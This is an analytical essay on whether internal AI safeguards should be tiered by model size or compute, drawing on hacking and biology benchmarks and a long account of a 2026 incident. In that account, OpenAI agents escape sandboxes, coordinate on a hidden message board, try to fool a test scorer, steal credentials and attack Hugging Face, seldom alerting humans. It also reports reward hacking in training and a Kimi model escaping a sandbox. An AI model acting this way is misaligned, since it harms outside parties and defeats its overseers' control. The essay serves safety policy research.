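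The formula C ≈ 6ND includes none of this spending, and it counts a token of carefully chosen practice material the same as a token of junk. That may partly explain why developers differ so much. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much performance from its compute as small developers did, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which Ho cites as a good example of what synthetic data can do.

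Distillation has an even larger effect on the count. A developer trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model, so the student benefits from compute that is counted only in the teacher's total. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters, though its own training took only about 3 per cent as much compute.

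Mertens and colleagues report that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell fiftyfold over the period they studied. Their comparison ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by pruning and distilling a larger model. The fall therefore applies to developers who already have a suitable larger model, but it overstates the drop for those starting from scratch.

A company that tiers its internal work by compute could correct for distillation by adding the teacher model's compute to the student's, or by placing the student in the teacher's tier until tests show it belongs in a lower one. Data quality is harder to correct for because it has no agreed unit.

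### Reinforcement learning

Developers can include reinforcement learning (RL) in training compute, but a FLOP of RL can add a very different amount of capability than a FLOP of pre-training. The clearest example is GPT-5, which, according to Epoch AI, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best models' scores were rising by about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5's lead equals about a year of progress.

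The effect goes well beyond one model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the highest score on the group's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so capability growth accelerated while compute grew at a steady rate.

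The strongest statistical evidence for scale mostly leaves out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded them because they had no data on how much computation these models used when answering. When they added ten of them, scale was still the largest factor at the frontier, but its effect was smaller. The finding that scale accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the best model's performance is about GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's later flagships work differently.

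The GPT-5 episode may have been temporary. A new method at first yields gains for little compute, and then developers scale it up too. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, compute would predict capability again once developers had exhausted the easy gains from RL. But a safeguard rule also has to work during the transition, when a small run with a new method may produce a developer's most capable model.

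### Inference compute

How long a trained model works on a problem also affects what it can do, and training compute doesn't include that work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots test results against the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score. For three tests of software exploitation, it plots performance against output tokens, the text the model generates as it reasons and acts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives figures for Sol, the largest model of that generation, and for GPT-5.5, the previous flagship.

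| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Progress through up to 16 steps towards running its own code, for each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 47.9% | 73.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit, with no partial credit | 15.1% at its peak | 24.9% in two hours, 33.7% in six |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find and reproduce a flaw in a large JavaScript engine | 45.8% | 71.2% |

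The ExploitGym result best isolates the effect of extra work. With Sol's weights and training compute unchanged, tripling the time limit raised its success rate by more than a third, equivalent to about 76 more working exploits on a benchmark of 869 challenges. Running more copies can also help. On SEC-Bench Pro, a setting that coordinates several agents in parallel raised Sol's score from 71.2 to 74.3 per cent.

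In the ExploitBench comparison, by contrast, Sol led GPT-5.5 by almost 26 points at a comparable budget of output tokens, so GPT-5.5 wasn't behind merely because it stopped sooner. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, a commentary on the chart from Sol's preview in June, notes that GPT-5.5 begins to level off shortly after 100,000 output tokens, while Sol is still climbing at the end of its curve. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while using about a third of the output tokens.

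Training therefore seems to affect how much a model can gain from working longer, as well as how well it does at the start. Once an older model's curve has flattened, giving it more tokens won't raise its score to Sol's. But OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so outsiders can't tell how much of Sol's advantage came from scale and how much from better methods.

Outside testers found a less uniform gap. According to OpenAI, the security firm Irregular judged Sol to be equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly better at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute found a bigger gap on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

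Developers can also trade training compute for inference compute. Tadepalli cites a 2023 estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute can reduce inference compute by about a factor of ten at the same performance. Conversely, a model given ten times as long to work might match one with at least ten times its training compute, as long as the extra time still improves its performance. A company that ranked these two models by training compute would put the first in a lower tier even if they performed equally well.

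For internal work, inference compute is easy to control because the developer sets the time limit, token budget and number of copies before the work begins. A ten-minute test could then require different safeguards from a week-long search for software flaws. Token budgets also affect capability test results, since a score at one budget is only a lower bound on what the model could do with a larger one.

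### Comparing one developer's current models

Compute looks like a strong predictor in the industry-wide data partly because the models differ so much in compute. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. A company deciding on tiers is more likely to compare two models whose compute differs by a factor of two or ten.

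At that distance, differences in efficiency can easily outweigh differences in compute. Among models from the same major developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match the performance of those at the 90th. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and is unrelated to model size, the chance that the larger of two models scores higher is roughly as follows.

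| Ratio of training compute | Chance that the larger model scores higher |
|---|---|
| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 99% |

With twice the compute, the larger model does better not much more than half the time. These figures probably understate how well compute predicts capability for a company that knows its own models well. The 41-fold spread includes errors in outside estimates of compute, and it mixes general models with specialised and fine-tuned ones. On the other hand, the spread was 186-fold on a test of difficult mathematics, where some developers had probably made a special effort. With that spread, the chance that a model with ten times the compute does better drops from 87 to 79 per cent. Developers can also train models deliberately for hacking, so the spread for hacking may be closer to that for mathematics than to that for a general exam.

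The slope is also flatter among larger models. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.10 among the smaller half of the major developers' models, but by only 0.47 among the larger half. Poor estimates of closed models' compute could account for some of that difference, because noise in a predictor makes its effect look weaker.

Size predicts capability better among models trained in a similar way. OpenAI describes Sol, Terra and Luna as three sizes of the same generation, and their ExploitBench scores follow that order, at 73.5, 52.9 and 33.2 per cent. But on NanoGPT, a test of improving the training of a small language model, OpenAI reports a higher score for Terra (14.5 per cent) than for Sol (9.7 per cent). A developer also can't use this order to place models from the previous generation. GPT-5.5 was a flagship, but its ExploitBench score falls between Terra's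 and Luna's.

A developer's internal models are usually more varied than a product family. At any time, they may include last year's flagship, a model distilled from this year's flagship, a model specialised for security work, and dozens of checkpoints from a single RL run. Two checkpoints from the same run can have almost identical training compute, even if the model learned to exploit software between them.

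## Can a smaller or specialised model be as dangerous as a larger one?

A developer that tiers its safeguards by model scale will apply lighter ones to its smaller models. This is sensible only if those models are much weaker in the abilities that make strict safeguards necessary.

### One family in three sizes

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because its three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, are different sizes but belong to the same generation. OpenAI charges a fifth as much per token for Luna as for Sol, but it rated all three High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI notes that no smaller member of a model family had previously received a High rating in any category.

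The models' hacking scores differ much more than their ratings do. The table shows each score as a percentage and the help the test provided.

| Test | Help supplied | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | A computer with common hacking tools | 96.7 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 88.1 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Source code, paths to the relevant files, broad type of flaw | 71.2 | 57.7 | 48.9 | 45.8 |
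| ExploitBench | Source code, short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it | 73.5 | 52.9 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym | Source code, description of the flaw, an input that already triggers it | 33.7 | 23.2 | 12.4 | 15.1 |

On capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, Luna's success rate was 85.2 per cent and Sol's was 96.7 per cent. The gap is small partly because Sol solves nearly all the puzzles, and Luna still failed more than four times as often. On ExploitGym, Luna's success rate was little more than a third of Sol's, although OpenAI found that all three model sizes improved there with more reasoning.

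OpenAI still rated Luna High because its threshold for that rating stays the same when a better model is released. In OpenAI's tests, Luna performed at about the level of GPT-5.4, an earlier flagship that the company had also rated High. A rule that relaxed safeguards for the smallest of the current models would have given Luna weaker safeguards than OpenAI's standards required for an equally capable model one or two generations earlier.

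The case for Luna's rating is weaker on some other tests. OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August 2026 and tested near-final versions of both. On CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, Sol scored above the company's High threshold and Luna fell below it. OpenAI also ran simulated attacks on small networks. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Sol passed ten of twelve scenarios and Luna passed eight of thirteen.

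Sol passed three scenarios that Luna failed: reverse-engineering a web server's program to break into it, using a leaked credential to gain wider access, and getting past software that watches a computer for signs of attack. The last skill is the most directly relevant to internal safeguards, because a developer's own monitoring is a similar defence. OpenAI still kept Luna's rating at High, which is the more cautious choice when tests disagree.

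OpenAI did rely on size when it ruled out Critical capability. In OpenAI's hardest hacking test, Sol had several days to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software and did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI then extended the finding to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and scored lower on easier tests. This is a sound use of scale. If the largest model in a family can't do something, the smaller ones probably can't either, provided the developer trained them similarly and confirmed their ranking on at least one relevant test. The inference doesn't work in the other direction, because a High rating for Sol is only weak evidence that Luna deserves one.

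The order was less regular in biology. One of OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down, and its pass mark is 80 per cent. Terra scored highest of the three models in July, at 84.1 per cent with refusals counted as correct, and in August the updated Luna scored higher than the updated Sol. These reversals may be noise, because OpenAI suspects that the test has become too easy to separate good models and each question is worth 1.7 points. Sol led on the other three tests in July, but the August versions of Sol and Luna each exceeded three of the four thresholds.

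The models shared a rating but didn't get identical safeguards. For the public release, OpenAI gave Sol and Terra detectors that read the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. Luna got an older type of classifier, backed by the same second-stage monitor as the others. OpenAI therefore used the models' measured abilities to adjust their safeguards after rating them.

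### Training data and the Kimi models

Unlike OpenAI's three models, which differ in size but share much of their training, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, are the same size but differ in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the earlier model as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

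Moonshot tests models' hacking ability on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. K3 solved 33.3 per cent of these tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 per cent, so a tier based on parameter count would have reflected almost none of this improvement.

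The company held that version back. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had seen hacking ability rise as post-training grew, and traced the rise to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the public model but kept the general coding tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the public model solved 81 per cent.

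Further training had added 57.2 points to K3's score, and removing the security data took away only 9.5 of them, so about five-sixths of the gain remained. The most likely explanation is that exploiting software mostly requires general software skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does to memory, and trying variations until one works. The public model also started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. However, the 9.5-point drop understates the effect of the removal, because the unfiltered version was already close to the maximum score. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

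The model's reinforcement learning included security tasks, so Maier is only partly right that nobody had trained it to hack on purpose. But the risk is real for a developer that classifies its own training runs, because a team may label a run as general coding and still end up with a model that can write exploits. A rule that reserved strict safeguards for runs labelled "cyber" would miss that run, and so would a rule based on parameter count.

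Moonshot ran the same test on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent. DeepSeek (2026) reports that the model has 552 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Kimi, with no more than 16 billion active at a time. It scored higher than the version of Kimi that Moonshot released but lower than the one it held back, so a decision about training data was enough to reverse the order. DeepSeek also reports that V4.1-Flash, the smallest model in its new family, outperforms its previous flagship, which it attributes to new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning.

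These scores need some caution because Moonshot wrote and ran the test, and wanted to show that its release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. A higher score for a rival's open model supports that claim. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more trustworthy than the one with DeepSeek, since Moonshot gained nothing by reporting that its data removal had so little effect.

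Kimi K3 is also a very large model that is mediocre at hacking. In a joint evaluation by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it beat other open models but could not reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A distilled model learns from another model's answers, so it would learn little about exploits if few of those answers dealt with them.

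### Smaller models in security tests

CAISI's published scores support a similar point about models of quite different sizes. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Moonshot's trillion-parameter K2, includes gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model released in two sizes. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active.

| Model | Parameters | CVE-Bench | Cybench | MMLU-Pro |
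|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 117 billion at most | 42.2 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 36.7 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 50.5 | 40.0 | 89.3 |

The smallest of the three models, gpt-oss, scored lowest on MMLU-Pro, the general exam that Mertens and colleagues used, but it beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking tests and Kimi on one of them. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, it also scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Opus 4, by 49.5 to 46.9. Kimi did better than gpt-oss at attacking web applications, so the smaller model did not always win. Neither size nor general knowledge predicted how the three models ranked at hacking.

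An update can raise a model's benchmark score without changing its size. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's original R1 scored 16.7 on Cybench, and a version of the same size released a few months later scored 35.5.

Companies have also begun to make models specifically for security work, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is built on GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the specialised model scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on SEC-Bench Pro, where they scored 69.8 and 63.1 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from fewer refusals, because a model for verified defenders does not need to refuse as many requests for exploits. The cause hardly matters for internal safeguards, because a model that is more likely to carry out an attack needs as much containment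 as one that is better at it.

Both of Neowin's figures for GPT-5.5 are well above the ones OpenAI gave for the same model in its GPT-5.6 launch results. A model's scores on tests with the same name can evidently differ by ten points or more, depending on the version of the test, the time limit and the software around the model. The gap between GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5 per cent and Sol's 33.7 therefore does not show that GPT-5.5-Cyber is better at exploitation.

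Claims about small models need care mainly because of how much help the models get in these tests. In nearly all of them, someone has already found the flaw, and the model gets the right program and often the right files or a description of the bug. An attacker, or an AI agent trying to get out of a sandbox, usually has to find the flaw first.

A small model can do well when tested on a single flawed function but poorly when searching a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model flags flawed functions 90 per cent of the time but also flags 5 per cent of sound ones. If a tester gives it only the flawed function, the model will seem to succeed nine times out of ten. If it has to search the whole program, it will raise about 500 false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm is real is less than one in 500. The model could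 still be dangerous if it can check what it flags by writing an input that triggers the flaw, which is a separate and harder skill.

False alarms were a problem for GPT-5.6 as well. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol Against GPT-5.5 for AI Code Security* found that the new models caught more than twice as many real flaws in its tests as GPT-5.5 did, but that a smaller share of their reports were correct. Luna was only slightly less accurate overall and cost a sixth as much for each real flaw found. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and argues that the software around a model matters as much as the model, so it has an interest in cheap models looking good. The cost still affects a developer's risk, because staff can afford to run many more copies of a cheap model.

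### Biological models and domain-specific thresholds

Biology has long been the standard example of a field where a small model might be dangerous. Biological sequence models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they can design or assess new sequences. They use nearly all of their training compute on one subject instead of spreading it across many, as general models do.

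President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters reaches the lower threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens and the higher one after a thousand times as many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

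The order's lower threshold took into account that a FLOP spent on one kind of data can carry more risk than a FLOP spent on another. Its weakness was that it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A general model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 5 per cent of them on biological sequences, would have spent 10²⁴ operations on biology. That is ten times the lower threshold, but neither threshold would cover the model.

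Checking training data directly avoids that problem. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that companies behind the frontier can adapt. It allows a developer to use light precautions if its models score below set levels on general benchmarks and on tests related to specific dangers, and were not specially trained on chemical or biological data. If any of these three conditions isn't met, the stricter measures apply, however small the model is. METR adds that biological design tools may need further precautions that the draft doesn't contain.

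The data condition is easy to apply. A developer knows what it plans to train on before the run starts, so it can check the condition as early as it can estimate compute. METR also uses compute, but to decide when to test again. Once a company is under the stricter measures, it repeats its full evaluation for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. The template is only an example, and its condition about special training leaves a company to decide how much biological data is too much.

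OpenAI's tests provide some direct evidence that specialised tools can beat a much larger general model, Sol. One test asks a model to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to particular proteins, and compares its designs with those of Ledidi, a free program built for this task. Over 550 tasks, Sol beat Ledidi 13.7 per cent of the time in July and 12.55 per cent in August. An older model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did slightly better, at 16.5 per cent. OpenAI would begin to worry at 90 per cent, so it considers these results reassuring about Sol. But they also give some reason to doubt that a general model's size sets the limit on what someone can design with AI.

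General models can close some of the gap by using specialised ones. In another of OpenAI's tests, models predict which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly. A simple method based on ESM-2, an open protein model, scored 0.288 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, and Sol scored 0.529. But Sol had 5,000 worked examples, a computer with a graphics chip, and an ESM model's numerical descriptions of the proteins. An internal workload that gives a general model access to biological tools may therefore need stricter treatment than either the model or the tools would alone.

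### Long attacks

The best evidence for treating the most powerful models more strictly comes from multi-step attacks. The UK institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that ends with data theft. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the best open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps are harder because they require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

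Models that perform similarly on short tests can perform very differently on long attacks, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole attack in about 72 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed in only 19 per cent. These figures are close to the UK institute's results, in which Sol succeeded in seven attempts out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two. The calculation is simplified, since real steps aren't equally hard and a model can often recover from a mistake.

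Running many copies of a smaller model only partly makes up for this. OpenAI found that when Sol spent days looking for flaws in well-defended software, its main difficulties were deciding which leads deserved more work and turning crashes into usable attacks, rather than searching widely enough. Extra copies of Luna would widen the search, but they would probably be worse than Sol at both of those tasks.

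It is less certain how far this supports tiering by scale. The UK institute's published tests of long attacks covered Sol but not Terra or Luna, so the evidence comparing these models comes from OpenAI's own simulated networks. The developers of the leading US models don't publish the models' sizes, and K3 fell well short of those models despite its 2.8 trillion parameters. The most capable models have an advantage in long attacks and will often be a developer's largest, but K3's size alone wasn't enough for it to reach the end of the network reliably.

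A model can also cause trouble inside a company without being able to carry out a long attack. The two agencies judged K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended business systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. According to Constantin, K3, which had solved only a third of Moonshot's exploit tasks, escaped from a test sandbox in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

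## What did the Hugging Face incident show about models of similar scale?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models of similar size took the same hacking test in the same week, and nearly all the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face ran on one of them. Size can't explain much of that difference, so the incident is useful for judging whether safeguards should depend on scale. But it wasn't an experiment, and the two models may have differed in several ways besides their training.

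### From evaluation to intrusion

The test was ExploitGym, where a model proves that its exploit works by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards. Each agent (a running copy of a model with its own task) worked in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. But the agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

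OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents whose tasks depended on missing files began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the service, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes, and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

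Isolation failed again within about a day. On July 8 agents regained internet access and set up a new message board, where they shared discoveries, assigned one another work and looked for ways to fool the test's scorer. By July 10 they had working Hugging Face credentials. From July 11 to 13 they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production server workers, gained administrator-level access to a computing cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and messaging system.

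Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems set off a security alert, and on July 20 the resulting investigation linked OpenAI's models to the attack.

The attack did not raise the agents' scores. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained by the wrong method, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so an agent could have passed by submitting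 the flag it already had.

### Each model's part

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model in the attack as an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI had trained it for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other things. Only a few staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "scale" means parameter count or training compute, or how close in scale the two models were.

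METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The table shows how much of the activity came from each of the two models, and also includes a third model that acted later.

| Model | Intended use | Agent records linked to the board | Share of agents in the attack | Main access gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | Internal research | 1,074 | About 95% | Administrator-level access to a Hugging Face cluster, and private code |
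| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public product | 122 | About 5% | Code running on a Hugging Face production worker, and rows from private datasets |
| Model from the Astra family | Internal only | Not counted | None reported | Administrator access to OpenAI's package service, on July 19 |

Sol played a small part in the attack, but some of its steps were serious. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit that another agent had developed and used it to run code on a production worker, although Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Another Sol agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Sol could therefore carry out at least some of the attack once other agents had worked out how.

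Sol agents also seem to have joined the attack less often after finding the board than the research model's agents did. If Sol agents made up 5 per cent of the 700 attackers, about 35 of the 122 that found the board took part, or roughly three in ten. For the research model, the figure is about 665 of 1,074, or roughly six in ten. These rates are more informative than the raw shares because they don't depend on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

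They still don't show that Sol was more reluctant. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many of the Sol agents that stayed out may have finished their work before the attack began. A model with shorter runs would then appear better behaved than one with longer runs, even if both would have made the same choice.

The third model was from the same family as Astra but had different post-training. Its agents used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this happened in a separate test run from the one in which agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure that day.

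OpenAI hasn't disclosed the third model's size, so it can't be included in the comparison of models of similar scale. Its case does suggest that the problem wasn't confined to one unusual research model. It also complicates any rule that refers to a model by name. A developer that reserves strict safeguards for "Astra" has to decide whether the rule also covers models with the same origins but different post-training, and in this case the rule would have needed to cover them.

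### Unsolvable tasks and long runs

The tasks had a large effect on which agents used the board. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's evaluation. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

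(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, though some may only have been very hard. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the flaw a model is told to use. That estimate is higher than OpenAI's 22 per cent, perhaps because models had passed some of those tasks without using the specified flaw, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

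Some agents had tasks they could not complete legitimately, and OpenAI's models rarely gave up. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents did refuse, but METR found that ethical concerns seldom changed what agents did. When it searched the records, it found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually did so.

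Participation also rose with reasoning effort. OpenAI gave agents a range of token budgets, some far larger than its products allow, to find the upper limit of their hacking ability. It reports that the agents behind most of the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some turned to riskier methods as they worked longer.

A longer run gives an agent more time to come across the board, so part of this relationship would appear even if the agent's inclinations never changed. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding the board in each hour of work, its chance of having found it is about 10 per cent after ten hours and 63 per cent after a hundred. OpenAI's figures don't separate this effect from a growing willingness to break rules, but either one makes a long run riskier than a short run of the same model.

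Long runs also gave some agents more influence. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task because the newcomer had a much larger budget left. While active, the newcomer issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work traceable to it. The newcomer also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to risk failing their own tasks for the group's benefit.

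None of this depends on model size, and a tier could account for both token budgets and impossible tasks before a run starts. Fixing or removing the broken tasks would also have made the test a better measure of hacking ability.

### Changes during training

OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed their environment in unauthorised ways more often as the run went on. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software library got access to the original and copied it. The scoring system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely later in training.

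The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as passing data to agents working on other tasks, rose sharply. A simple count of incidents would therefore not have shown the deterioration.

The technical report attributes this communication, a failure of isolation, partly to legitimate training. OpenAI wanted a product whose models could delegate work and share information, so it teaches them to do this through an official collaboration tool. It believes some models kept doing so where the tool was switched off.

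A tier based on parameter count would not have reflected this change, and training compute would increase just as much in a run that made the model safer. A developer has to inspect the model's behaviour during training to notice the difference.

### How far the comparison holds

The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of agents launched with each model, which neither METR nor OpenAI has published. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents across several models. The board records include 8.8 research-model agents for each Sol agent. If OpenAI launched the two models in that ratio, their agents found the board at the same rate. The number of agents alone would explain the research model's share of the attack only if the launch ratio were about 19 to one.

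Token budgets are another possible explanation. OpenAI varied them and removed some of the details from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. If the research model generally got larger budgets, its agents had more time to find the board and were more likely to be running when the attack began. Training for persistence could have had a similar effect by making agents use more of the budget they had.

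The research model was also trained while the earlier message board and unintended internet access existed. It may have learned that the package service was a good place to look for other agents, rather than becoming more inclined to break rules in general. Sol agents without that experience might have been just as persistent but less likely to try the same thing. The available evidence can't separate the effects of the training OpenAI intended from those of the faulty environment.

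The remedy depends on which cause mattered more. If it was persistence training, a developer should put any model with similar training in a stricter tier. If it was exposure to the board, the developer should treat a model as suspect after its training environment has leaked, whatever the purpose of the training. OpenAI had blocked the known routes and rebuilt the package service before restarting the tests, but that didn't remove anything the model had already learned.

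The two models may also have differed in capability. OpenAI calls the research model "highly capable" but hasn't published its scores alongside Sol's, and Pachocki admitted that the company had underestimated it. If it was much better than Sol at finding new flaws, capability explains part of the difference in their behavior, leaving less for propensity to explain. Either way, a tier based on size would have treated the two models alike.

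The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 700 attackers read the same board and acted on one another's discoveries, so for estimating how often a model of this kind will attack an outside company, the incident is closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones. A lucky find by one agent could draw in hundreds of others. If a few early discoveries had gone differently, the attack might not have happened, or Sol might have played a larger part.

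METR and Redwood's findings are quite reliable on the number of agents involved, but less so on the agents' motives. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their records produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The reported split between the research model and Sol is therefore probably about right.

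Their access was narrower on other questions. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope covered June 26 to July 13 but excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they couldn't test it and Sol on the same tasks with the same budgets. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

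Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on Sol to analyse them, even though Sol was one of the two models in the attack. In one case, Sol didn't make clear that an agent's disguised change to a Hugging Face repository was malicious. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The incident is evidence against using size alone to choose between tiers for models near the frontier. Two models of similar scale had very different roles, and every plausible explanation involves something other than size. The evidence doesn't establish how much of the difference came from persistence training, and it provides little basis for comparing either model with a much smaller one.

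### Which tiering rule would have caught it?

A size-based rule could have helped if OpenAI had applied it to evaluations. The research model was about as large as Sol, so a threshold somewhat below Sol's size would have put both in the strict tier. But the rule would have given no reason to watch the research model more closely than Sol. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Work that gets strict monitoring | Training runs in May | Research model in July | Sol in July |
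|---|---|---|---|
| Public products | No | No | Yes |
| Models near Sol's size or larger | Only if they were that large | Yes | Yes |
| Models with High hacking ability in tests | Only if tested first | Only if tested first | Yes |
| Hacking tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| All work with tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule based on measured capability could have taken effect too late, because ExploitGym was one of the tests OpenAI used to measure hacking ability. Such a rule therefore needs a cautious assumption about models that nobody has finished testing.

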